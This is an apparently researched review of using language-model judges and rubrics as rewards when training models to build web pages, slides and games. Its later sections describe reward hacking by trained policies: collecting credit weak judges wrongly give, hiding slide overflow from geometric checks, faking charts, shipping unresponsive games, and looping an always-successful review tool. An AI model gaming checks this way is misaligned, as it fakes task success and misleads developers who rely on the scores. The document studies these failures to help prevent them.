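A judge can also be inconsistent, scoring page A above page B but picking B when it compares the two directly. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on text answers and found that their scores matched their direct comparisons only 46% to 61% of the time. Size didn't help, since the rate was 52.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and 60.6% for a model with 8 billion. Yang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge, partly by rewarding it for giving the same result both ways, and it reached 65.5%. Their test set came from the same process as their training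 data, so the improvement might be smaller on other data.

### Code or screenshots?

Li and colleagues also varied what the judge could see. These are the agreement rates when it compared two pages:

| Judge | Screenshots only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
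| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.6% | 64.7% | 66.4% |

Removing the code lowered the judges' performance by 3.7 to 10.7 points, while removing the screenshots lowered it by at most 2.6. In pointwise scoring, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better without the screenshots.

The best input for a judge of design, whether code, a screenshot or a video, seems to depend on what the labels measure. The annotators had used the pages and put function first, and a screenshot of the first screen shows little about function. In Dai and colleagues' WebVR tests, by contrast, experts chose the page that looked closer to a recording, and judges did better with a video of the page than with its code.

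### How the capture can change the verdict

Even for looks, a screenshot is only one view of a page. The settings that produce it can change the judge's answer when the page itself stays the same:

| Setting | Example on the landing page |
|---|---|
| Window size | A sign-up button 820 pixels down is visible in a window 900 pixels high but not in one 768 pixels high. |
| Page length | A full-length screenshot doesn't show where the first screen ends. If software shrinks it from 6,000 to 1,500 pixels, 16-pixel text becomes 4 pixels high. |
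| Fonts | If a font fails to load, the browser substitutes another. A wider one can push the headline onto a third line and the button off the first screen. |
| Animation | A headline that fades in may still be pale when the browser takes the picture. Sections that appear on scrolling may leave blank gaps. |
| Hidden states | Menus, error messages and the screen after sign-up stay out of the picture until someone clicks. |

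A capture problem does the most harm when it affects only some of the pages in a group. Take the four landing pages from the first section, where page A met every criterion and had an advantage of 1.26. Suppose its button fades in over one second and the browser takes the screenshot immediately. The judge fails the button, page A's reward drops from 1 to 0.625, and its advantage becomes −0.23. Training now makes the best page in the group less likely, and over many groups the policy would learn to avoid animation.

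ReLook uses local fonts and takes three screenshots over two seconds, which helps with some of these problems, but not those that appear only after scrolling or a click.

*WebDevJudge* gives some idea of how much a first screenshot leaves out. Besides the page pairs, Li and colleagues built a set of 502 small tasks on web pages, such as opening a tab or editing a question, and checked by hand which ones worked. Of the 223 that failed, 36% involved an element that was present but did nothing, which a screenshot can't show. Another 31% involved a missing element, which a screenshot can show only if it captures the right part of the page in the right state. Only one or so involved a missing animation, so the set provides almost no evidence about motion. Bougie and colleagues note that their own screenshot-based system can't observe delayed feedback, recovery from errors or what happens when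 a user fills in a form.

A developer can measure capture effects by capturing the same page at several window sizes and times, grading every version with the same judge, and counting the verdicts that change. If the verdict on "the button is visible without scrolling" changes with the window size, the criterion needs to include a size. A change in the verdict on "the spacing is consistent" means the judge or the capture is at fault.

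### Missing what works and passing what doesn't

Some errors have nothing to do with the picture. One page in *WebDevJudge* was supposed to have a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", but the row was labelled "Presentation". Judges were instructed to accept equivalent features. A person accepted the row, but a language model and an agent that operated the page both rejected it.

Li and colleagues give examples of this fault but don't report how often it happens. It could affect training. If a rubric requires a "Sign up" button and the page has one marked "Start free", a literal judge takes away the points. The policy then learns to copy the rubric's wording, or the wording rubrics usually contain.

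The 502 small tasks show the opposite fault, which is to pass features that don't work. Li and colleagues report precision and recall, from which the rates below follow:

| Judge | Working features it passed | Broken features it passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 90% | 43% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 94% | 51% | 73.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 70% | 19% | 75.1% |

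GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5 have the same accuracy but would produce very different rewards. GPT-4.1 finds code that looks relevant and often treats it as working, so the policy can earn points for buttons that do nothing. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that clicks through the page, catches most of those buttons but marks many working features as broken because it can't complete the task itself.

Combining the language model with the agent raised agreement on the page pairs by only a little over one point. An interactive feature passed if either the model or the agent accepted it, and the model judged everything else.

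### Steady judges that disagree with each other

A judge that gives the same answer every time may still give one that other judges would not. The clearest figures come from *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used four models to rate conversations between AI agents and simulated users. The models gave scores from 1 to 5 on qualities such as efficiency, coherence and the mental effort demanded of the user. As with design, no fixed check can measure these qualities.

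Each judge's scores were consistent, varying by at most 2.2% of their average across 20 runs on five conversations. This is close to what one would expect, because the judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

The judges agreed with each other much less. The intraclass correlation estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the conversations. It was between 0.49 and 0.58 for a single judge, depending on the quality being scored, and between 0.80 and 0.85 for the average of all four.

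The higher figures are not a separate discovery. They follow from the single-judge figure r and the number of judges k:

**reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

With r = 0.5, averaging two judges' scores gives a reliability of 0.67, averaging four gives 0.8 and averaging eight gives 0.89. A developer who measures r on a few hundred pages can estimate how many judges are worth using. But the formula only predicts whether another panel of similar judges would give similar averages, so it can't detect a preference that all the judges share.

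*PrefIx* checks its judges against people. Five volunteers rated 20 conversations, and their average scores had correlations of 0.52 to 0.78 with the judges' scores. These are rough estimates because there were so few conversations.

The developer's choices add to the disagreement. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) combined ten recent models with three prompt lengths and four rating scales to make 120 judges. The judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, and the study compared their ratings with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people on a scale from 1 to 7.

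On average, the judges' overall scores were off by only 0.11 points. But errors on individual items matter more under GRPO, and these averaged 0.37 points for sentiment and exceeded half a point for 83% of the toxicity judges. People also agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, and whether a page looks good is probably at least as subjective as toxicity.

Some of the design choices had surprising effects:

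- **Scale:** changing only the rating scale could move a judge's average toxicity score by as much as 0.93 points. Most of the trouble came from a scale running from −3 to 3, perhaps because judges took 0 to mean "neutral" instead of the midpoint.
- **Prompt:** longer prompts with examples brought toxicity ratings closer to people's but made little difference to sentiment.
- **Model:** the choice of model largely determined whether scores ran high or low. No model was best throughout. GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten in four of the twelve toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others.

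In a second task, 60 judges decided whether answers to difficult questions matched a known solution. They were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure partly reflects agreement among the judges, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judges shared it. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Asking the models to reason less changed almost nothing.

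Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend using two or three models. Averaging three reduced the error in the overall score by 35% to 37%.

### Judges that agree more than experts do

Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (Yao, Ghorbany and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution, though it studies a different visual task. The researchers showed street-view photos of houses to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked 12 multiple-choice questions about each house, such as what condition it was in, how safe it was and how walkable the area looked. Each model went through the photos five times, with the questions in a different order each time.

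Six people with expertise in architecture answered the same questions for 25 of the photos. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. The last column is the correlation between each model's most common answers and the experts':

| Raters | Agreement (alpha) | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, five runs | 0.979 | 0.803 |
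| Gemini 3.1 Pro, five runs | 0.956 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.4, five runs | 0.940 | 0.788 |
| All three models, fifteen runs | 0.920 | not reported |
| Six experts | 0.635 | not applicable |

Unsurprisingly, one model agrees with itself more than six people agree with each other. The fourth row is more informative because most of its pairs of runs come from different models. These models, from three companies, agree with each other far more than the experts do, but that doesn't make them better than the experts or guarantee that they match expert opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest to the experts' answers, though the ranking of the models is uncertain with 25 photos.

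Agreement among the models was also much higher here than in *PrefIx*, perhaps partly because of the form of the questions. Yao and colleagues defined each possible answer, while the explicit error lists that Ikezogwo and colleagues tried were open-ended and unstable. Rewriting vague criteria as closed questions with defined answers will probably raise agreement, but a developer still needs designers to answer the same questions to learn whether accuracy has risen too.

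### Putting disagreement into the reward

If judges differ, simply averaging their scores discards the information in their disagreement. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used that information in training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science prompts, with the same rubrics, using one of five judges at a time.

The choice of judge greatly affected the results of training. On HealthBench, the model scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 (with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge) and 0.339 (with GPT-4o-mini) afterward. Training with DeepSeek-V3.1 gave better results on communication and emergency referrals, and training with GPT-4o-mini on complex answers and expressing uncertainty.

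Their method, RaRE, uses two judges. Each reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 5. RaRE then does three things:

1. It looks at the probability that the judge assigned to each of the five ratings, not just at the one it chose. From these it calculates the expected rating E and the variance, which is high when the judge was torn between ratings.
2. It averages the two expected ratings, giving more weight to the judge with the lower variance.
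3. If the two ratings are too far apart, it replaces the output's reward with the average of the other outputs in the group. The output's advantage is then zero, so it has no effect on the policy.

The formulas are:

**confidence c = 1 / (1 + variance)**

**reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (5 × (c₁ + c₂))**

**disagreement = (higher rating − lower rating) / 4**

Suppose RaRE used two judges to grade a landing page. The first gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5, so its expected rating is 4.1, its variance 0.09 and its confidence about 0.92. The second is split evenly between 2 and 4, so its expected rating is 3, its variance 1 and its confidence 0.5. The reward is about 0.74, compared with 0.71 for a plain average. The judges' disagreement is 1.1 / 4, or about 0.28, just under the limit of 0.30 that Liu and colleagues used for medicine. If the second judge's expected rating had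 been 2.8, RaRE would have left the page out of the update.

The results on HealthBench were:

| Judges | How RaRE or its variants combined them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | not applicable | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | not applicable | 0.338 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
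| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges' scores worked less well than using the better judge alone. The gain came from dropping outputs on which the judges disagreed, although this removed only about 5% of outputs in the Gemini and DeepSeek runs. The full method, RaRE, beat the best single judge by 2.5 points and led on all seven HealthBench themes. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader, but RaRE still came first when a model from another family regraded the answers. On GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, RaRE led by only 0.412 to 0.406, and the difference was not statistically significant.

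However, the method looks fragile. On a smaller set of prompts, the score fell from 0.314 to 0.273 with a limit of 0.35, which removed just 2% of outputs, but rose to 0.330 with a limit of 0.30. Such a small change in the data seems unlikely to matter so much unless scores also vary a lot between training runs. The reported margins of error on HealthBench cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between runs, so the gain of 2.5 points needs repeating.

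RaRE has been tried only on text and could work differently on pages. Judges may disagree most about unusual designs, in which case the policy would learn mainly from conventional ones. Dropping outputs that judges disagree on also discards cases in which one judge is right. If only one judge notices that the headline overlaps the photograph, the page may get an advantage of zero instead of a penalty. If neither notices, they agree, and the page keeps its full reward.

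## How do models raise the score without improving the design?

Training makes a judge's mistakes more harmful because GRPO reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake. The policy can therefore learn to exploit those mistakes without any intent to cheat.

A score can rise without the page improving in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the page doesn't meet, for example by passing a sign-up button as near the top of the page when it is three screens down. Or the page may meet the criterion without being any better. If the rubric asks for customer quotes, the policy can add eight invented ones, and even an accurate judge will pass the page. A better judge helps with the first problem, but the second requires a better rubric.

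### Credit for unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured both problems in a May 2026 study. They used only text tasks (medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub), so the percentages may not apply to web pages.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO under a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately under a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On answers from the untrained policy, the two judges compared with the panel's majority as follows:

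| Judge | Subject | Agreed with the panel | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

A strong judge doesn't have to be large. GPT-OSS-20B, a sixth of the size, agreed with the panel on 90% to 91% of criteria.

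To track what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues tested it on 300 prompts per subject every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

**exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)**

Here w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits a landing page with meeting three criteria, weighted 3, 2 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects the first credit. The rate is 3/6, or 50%. The measure is cautious, because the rate would be zero if even one panel model had accepted that credit.

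| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run, the share of the weak judge's new credit that went to criteria the whole panel rejected had risen to about two-thirds. The rise is more informative than the level, because a judge's random mistakes also show up as new credit and would keep the share above zero even if the policy had learned nothing about the judge. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

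Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, confirmed that the policy trained with the weak judge was getting worse. That policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's reward remained high. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits in a sentence, then grouped the explanations into three types. The interface examples here are invented:

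| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | What the page has |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Each plan shows its price and its cancellation terms | Prices, but no cancellation terms |
| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The page says that the trial needs no credit card | A button marked "Start free trial" |
| The judge accepts a loose match | 29.4% | An error message appears beside the field that caused it | A general error message at the top of the form |

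GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more of the answers that these judges already credited wrongly, and it doesn't seem to have found an unusual trick.

The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was marking a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one of its two requirements. A rubric writer can prevent this by splitting the criterion, but this risks the misleading partial credit that Mehta and colleagues warned about.

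### Meeting the rubric with a worse answer

Using the strong judge removed most of the wrong credit, so the medical run that used it is a good test of the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three judges to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but they preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

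The judges also rated five qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Only one had improved:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to presence criteria, which are met when the answer contains a certain fact, disclaimer or kind of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria for avoiding something undesirable or for claims whose truth the judge had to check. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

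Under such a rubric, an extra sentence may raise the score and seldom lowers it. A landing-page rubric that lists a price table, security badges, customer quotes and answers to common questions would reward a page for including all of them, which could make the page so crowded that nobody notices the headline. The error-only rewards that Ikezogwo and colleagues proposed have the opposite bias, toward leaving things out.

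Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation. They did not test it by retraining the model with more weight on faults. More penalties may not fix the problem, since adding them to RubricHub's medical rubrics lowered the HealthBench score.

The assessment that the answers got worse also comes from models, with no doctors involved. If that assessment is right, replacing the weak judge with a stronger one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

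### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. It needs only the policy:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability that the policy assigns to each token of those answers with the rubric in view.
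3. Calculate it again for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

Suppose the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less likely when the policy can't see the rubric. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as it would with it.

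In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's reward did, and then leveled off or reversed. The weak judge's own reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so a developer watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop training early.

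The signal doesn't reveal a bad rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Slides that hide what doesn't fit

A policy that produces rendered output can also exploit the way a program measures it. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, gives examples from training a model to write slides in HTML. The reward had three levels:

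- **Code:** rules about position, spacing, color and type, along with checks for invented or duplicate images.
- **Rendered page:** the actual size and position of each element in the browser.
- **Picture:** signs of poor composition, such as abnormal areas of empty space.

While training to make slides, GLM-5 cut off content that was too long and manipulated the spacing to satisfy the geometric checks. The developers changed the renderer so that these tricks no longer affected the measurements. The share of slides with the required 16:9 shape rose from 40% to 92%. The *GLM-5* paper shows examples of the tricks but doesn't report how often they occurred before or after the change. People preferred GLM-5's slides to the earlier GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons, but the models differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence about the effect of the new renderer.

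Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain how such a trick works in *AeSlides*. They trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model from the same developer, with fixed checks on slide layout. One check measures the full height of the content. A slide 1,280 pixels wide should be 720 high, so it fails if its content is 900 pixels high. But the model could write code that hides anything below 720 pixels. The slide would then pass, even though viewers couldn't see the last 180 pixels of content.

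Another check looked for large areas with little variation between pixels, which are usually empty space. The policy learned to fill these areas with textured backgrounds or photographs. Pan and colleagues removed the hiding instructions before measuring the height. They also removed background images and blurred the slide slightly before looking for empty space. Like *GLM-5*, Pan and colleagues describe the exploits but not how often they occurred.

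After training with the repaired checks, 85% of slides had the right shape, up from 36%, and the average human rating rose from 3.31 to 3.56. But if the check ignores background images, it can count a slide built around a photograph as empty, which reduces the reward for making such slides.

A policy can pass the checks in training without learning the general skill. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) used five similar checks and rewarded only presentations that rendered. On a benchmark resembling its training tasks, one version of its 27-billion-parameter model scored a perfect 1.00 for slide shape. On a different set of tasks, that version scored 0.58. The starting model scored 0.93 on those tasks, and 0.70 after fine-tuning on examples.

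### Games that only look playable

A more serious failure occurred in the training of CogEvol, a family of models that make slides and interactive pages for teaching. The first reward for interactive pages was based entirely on still pictures (*CogEvol*, 2026). The developers noticed a problem when they made games a third of the training data for a 4-billion-parameter model and its game score fell by 12.1 points. The model was producing games that had an attractive opening screen but didn't respond properly to the player.

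The developers added a test of interaction to the reward and retrained from the same checkpoint with the same data and schedule. This time the game score rose by 5.8 points. Because only the reward had changed, this is unusually good evidence that the reward caused the failure.

They also applied the new scoring to every earlier model. The results for the 27-billion-parameter version show how much the old reward had hidden:

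| Model | Games | All interactive pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on interactive pages | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| Trained with the old reward | 18.8 | 59.6 |
| Trained with the new reward | 57.6 | 63.7 |

Under the old scoring, games seemed to drop by 9.7 points, but they really dropped by about 36. Even the corrected overall average barely shows this, because only 60 of the 500 test pages are games and the other types improved. To see a drop like this, a developer needs to look at each type of page separately.

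Re-scoring the baselines matters because changing the reward can change the scale of the scores. An earlier, stricter version of the judge had lowered all scores by about 25 points, so comparing a new model's score with an old model's recorded score would have made good training look harmful. Checking the test also matters. A bug had left the requested topic out of the evaluation prompts, and fixing it reduced the apparent gain from two training runs from 11.6 points to 4.8.

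The new test opens the page in a browser, presses anything that looks like a start button, tries the other controls and records what changes. The first version compared the page's text and layout before and after each action, so it could pass a broken simulation if a timer elsewhere on the page had changed. The current version records the drawing commands in the area where the game or simulation appears. It first waits without touching anything so that it can subtract animation that happens without input.

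Interaction has a weight of 0.3 out of a total of 1.2, so an otherwise perfect page that is unresponsive could still earn 0.75. To prevent this, the zero reward for pages that don't render also applies to pages where none of the controls the test can operate has any effect, and to simulations that stay blank after the test presses start.

The new reward is also used to score the benchmark, which favors the model trained on it. Hand testing gives some independent support for the new reward. Of 24 pages from an earlier system trained with the old reward, 6 were unusable, compared with 3 of 30 from the final model. All eight games among the final model's pages were playable on entry. The prompts differed and the samples were small, so *CogEvol* treats these results only as an indication. On an outside benchmark of interactive explanations, the models trained with the old and new rewards scored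 almost the same (57.96 and 57.50), but the model trained with the new reward produced error-free pages on 123 of 127 topics, compared with 116 for the other.

The interaction test can't perform actions such as dragging a card into the right slot, so it leaves controls that need them out of the score. It also detects that something changed, but not whether the change was right. A policy could earn credit for a quiz button that only changes color, whichever answer the student picks.

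### Pages simplified for an interaction judge

Testing interaction can create the opposite problem. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes WebCatalyst, a model trained mostly on requests for small browser games. An agent played each game for up to eight turns. A judge rated the screenshots and the result of each action, then gave the whole session a score from 0 to 100.

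The policy learned to make simpler games, which scored well. These games kept a few interactions that were easy to verify but lost visual detail and other features, and the judge did not detect the loss. On a separate benchmark with its own agent and scoring, the function score rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but the appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Visual Anchor, compares each game with a reference. Before training, GPT-5.5 makes its own game for every request. During training, a judge compares the best screenshot of the policy's game with the best screenshot of the reference. If the policy's game is clearly worse in layout, visual hierarchy or completeness, it receives a penalty of up to 100 points:

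**reward = (interaction score − penalty) / 100**

A bare game with an interaction score of 80 and a penalty of 15 gets 0.65. A richer one with a score of 72 and no penalty gets 0.72. The penalty applies only when a game looks worse than the reference, so a different layout doesn't lose points merely for being different. This avoids part of the problem with rewarding similarity to a single picture.

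| Training reward | Appearance | Function |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.5 | 56.1 |
| Interaction judge | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| With the starting model's own pages as references | 82.7 | 57.3 |
| With GPT-5.5's pages as references | 82.3 | 58.2 |
| With GPT-5.5's pages and credit for the code that ran | 87.5 | 63.2 |

The references restored appearance, but games lost about half of their gain in function. On ordinary websites, accuracy on functional and visual tests rose from 52.2% to 56.8% when Wang and colleagues added references from GPT-5.5. Using the starting model's own pages as references worked nearly as well at first, but several measures declined later in training, so a weak reference may allow the policy to get worse again.

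GRPO normally gives every token in a page the same advantage. For the last row, Wang and colleagues traced which functions ran when an action succeeded and gave the tokens in those functions more of the credit. The scores for function and appearance both improved, so a page can work better without looking worse.

An anchor is limited by its references, so the judge may mistake a deliberately sparse design for an incomplete one, especially if GPT-5.5 tends to fill the screen. The comparison also uses each game's best screenshot, so a game with a polished title screen can score well even if its final screen is ugly.

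*WebUIProof* (2026) addresses minimal pages more directly. Its reward combines scores for appearance and interaction with a small bonus for richer code, such as a more developed structure and working responses to events. This discourages pages that look acceptable but do nothing. But such a bonus can also encourage unnecessary code, especially when the reward depends on code alone.

### Penalties that push the policy elsewhere

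A penalty covers only tricks that the developer has already noticed, though for those it seems the simplest response. *CogEvol* added a penalty for fake charts after its slide model began drawing charts out of styled text to avoid the rules for real ones. The paper doesn't report how often the model did this. The slide rules went through five versions, each of which fixed something the policy had just learned to exploit.

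An explicit penalty can also make the policy avoid more than the trick it targets. Pan and colleagues repaired their measurements instead, because explicit penalties made the policy quickly abandon whole patterns in which errors were common, which narrowed the range of its designs. For example, a model that makes mistakes with three-column slides might stop using three columns.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) report the extreme case in *Learning to Present*. Their policy made presentations by calling tools, such as those for searching the web and creating a slide. It lost points for each failed call and earned a bonus of 0.01 for each successful one. The tool for reviewing the presentation always reported success, even when there were no slides.

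At step 200, the policy completed 46 of 48 test presentations. By step 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 turns and produced no slides. Over the same period, its average training reward rose from about −0.65 to about −0.1. The reward formula worked as written, since every review was a successful call.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame three features of the setup. Using the review tool carried no risk, and nothing limited how far the policy could drift from the starting model. They also compared only two outputs per prompt, so GRPO gave one an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however small the difference between them. They suggest, but did not test, penalizing calls to tools that change nothing or reducing the bonus with each use.

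Limiting how far the policy drifts during training is not always necessary. In *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation*, removing the limit gave equal or better scores on tasks like those in training. The reward gave no points to presentations that failed to render, so the policy had no comparable way to get unearned points.

### What a stronger judge can miss

Stronger judges reduce wrong credit, as the Scale AI results show, but a model that grades text well may still see layouts poorly. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with their fixed checks on slides that trained annotators had labeled. They used a measure that gives the chance of ranking a random flawed slide as worse than a random sound one, so that 0.5 is no better than a coin flip:

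| Fault | GPT-5.2 | Fixed check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong slide shape | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Too much empty space | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Colliding elements | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Visual imbalance | 0.77 | 0.83 |

A fixed check is the better defence against these faults, and it takes almost no compute. For qualities that only a judge can assess, the judge's instructions may matter as much as the model doing the judging. CogEvol's judge originally gave 91% of one model's pages full marks for scientific correctness, which left little for training to improve. After the developers described what each score should mean, only 3% got full marks. The judge's rank correlation with human ratings of 128 pages also rose from 0.67 to 0.74.

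A second judge may not help much, because Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges made the same kinds of mistakes and might well accept the same loose match. If the rubric rewards quotes, a stronger judge or a larger panel will still give credit for eight invented customer quotes.

### Revising the rubric during training

The remaining defence is to change the rubric when high scores stop matching good results. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) automates this for small interfaces that help a user complete a task, such as changing a flight. A judge's score is the reward in ordinary training, because testing every interface with a user would cost too much. In each audit, Claude Opus 5 revises the reward:

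1. A simulated user operates a sample of the interfaces, and a second agent carries out the requested action.
2. A program checks whether the database ends up exactly as it should.
3. The auditor compares this result with the judge's score, treating a score of at least 0.5 as a prediction of success.
4. It looks for interfaces that scored well but failed, and for ones that worked but scored badly.
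5. It rewrites the criteria or the scoring rules and applies them to stored interfaces before accepting the change.

The fifth step is similar to CogEvol's re-scoring. The stored interfaces stay the same, so any change in their scores must come from the new reward.

This can correct both kinds of failure. The auditor can tighten a criterion if the judge keeps passing forms that can't submit the user's choice, and add a missing one if interfaces meet every criterion and still fail. But the auditor needs a result that a program can check. For the accounting app, a simulated visitor could try to sign up, and the database would show whether it succeeded. That test would expose a broken button or a missing form field, but not an ugly page, because ugliness wouldn't stop the visitor from signing up.

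## Do rubric scores match what experts and users prefer?

Whether a page is ugly is a matter of human judgment, and people often disagree. If two designers prefer different pages in the same pair, a judge's scores can't match both of them. This disagreement limits how often any judge can agree with designers, whatever rubric it uses.

### How far designers agree

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) measured how often professional designers agree on which of two mobile screens is better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced screens from 100 descriptions, which gave 600 pairs. Twenty designers each picked the better screen in every pair, with no ties allowed. On average, two designers agreed 62.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.25). Agreement fell to 38.6% when they also had to match on whether the winner was "better" or "much better".

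The designers agreed most on forms (72%), which usually have one clear purpose. They agreed least on login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of legal terms (54% to 57%). Thirteen of them later explained their choices on 106 closely split pairs. They largely had the same concerns but different preferences. Some preferred a calm screen with few options, and others a dense one that showed more at once. Some found light themes trustworthy, while others found dark ones premium. They also disagreed about decorative images and about whether one button should dominate the screen. Whoever writes a rubric for the accounting app's landing page has to choose a side on each of these questions or leave it out.

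The 62.4% agreement rate between designers also limits how often a judge can match an individual designer. If 75% of designers prefer the same screen in every pair, two designers picked at random agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, almost exactly the measured rate. A judge that always chose the majority's favorite would then match a randomly chosen designer 75% of the time.

Designers agree more on some real pairs than on others, which lowers that limit. If designers were unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, two designers would still agree 62.5% of the time, but the best possible judge would also match a given designer only 62.5% of the time. With this level of agreement between designers, the limit for a judge that gives everyone the same answer is therefore between 62.5% and 75%. A judge tested against the majority of a large panel could in principle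 reach 100%, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret unless we know whether the labels record one designer's choices or a panel's majority.

GPT-5 matched individual designers' choices 57.7% of the time. When Peng and colleagues trained a small model on 360 of one designer's choices, it reached 60.2%, compared with 57.5% when they trained it on everyone's choices. The gain is small and each designer's test had only 120 pairs, but it suggests that some apparent judge errors are differences in taste.

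Ordinary users also differ in taste. Bougie and colleagues trained a model to predict how visitors would rate a website's looks on a scale of 1 to 9. It predicted the exact rating 43.5% of the time when given the visitor's profile and 35.5% of the time when given a generic one.

### Predicting real users' votes

Code Arena is a site where a user asks for a web page, two anonymous models each build one, and the user votes for the better result. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used 6,858 of these votes from July 2026 to find out what evidence a judge needs. They kept only pairs in which both sites built successfully, the user spent one to ten minutes on them, and the vote wasn't a tie. The requests ranged from games and simulations to brand sites and data tools.

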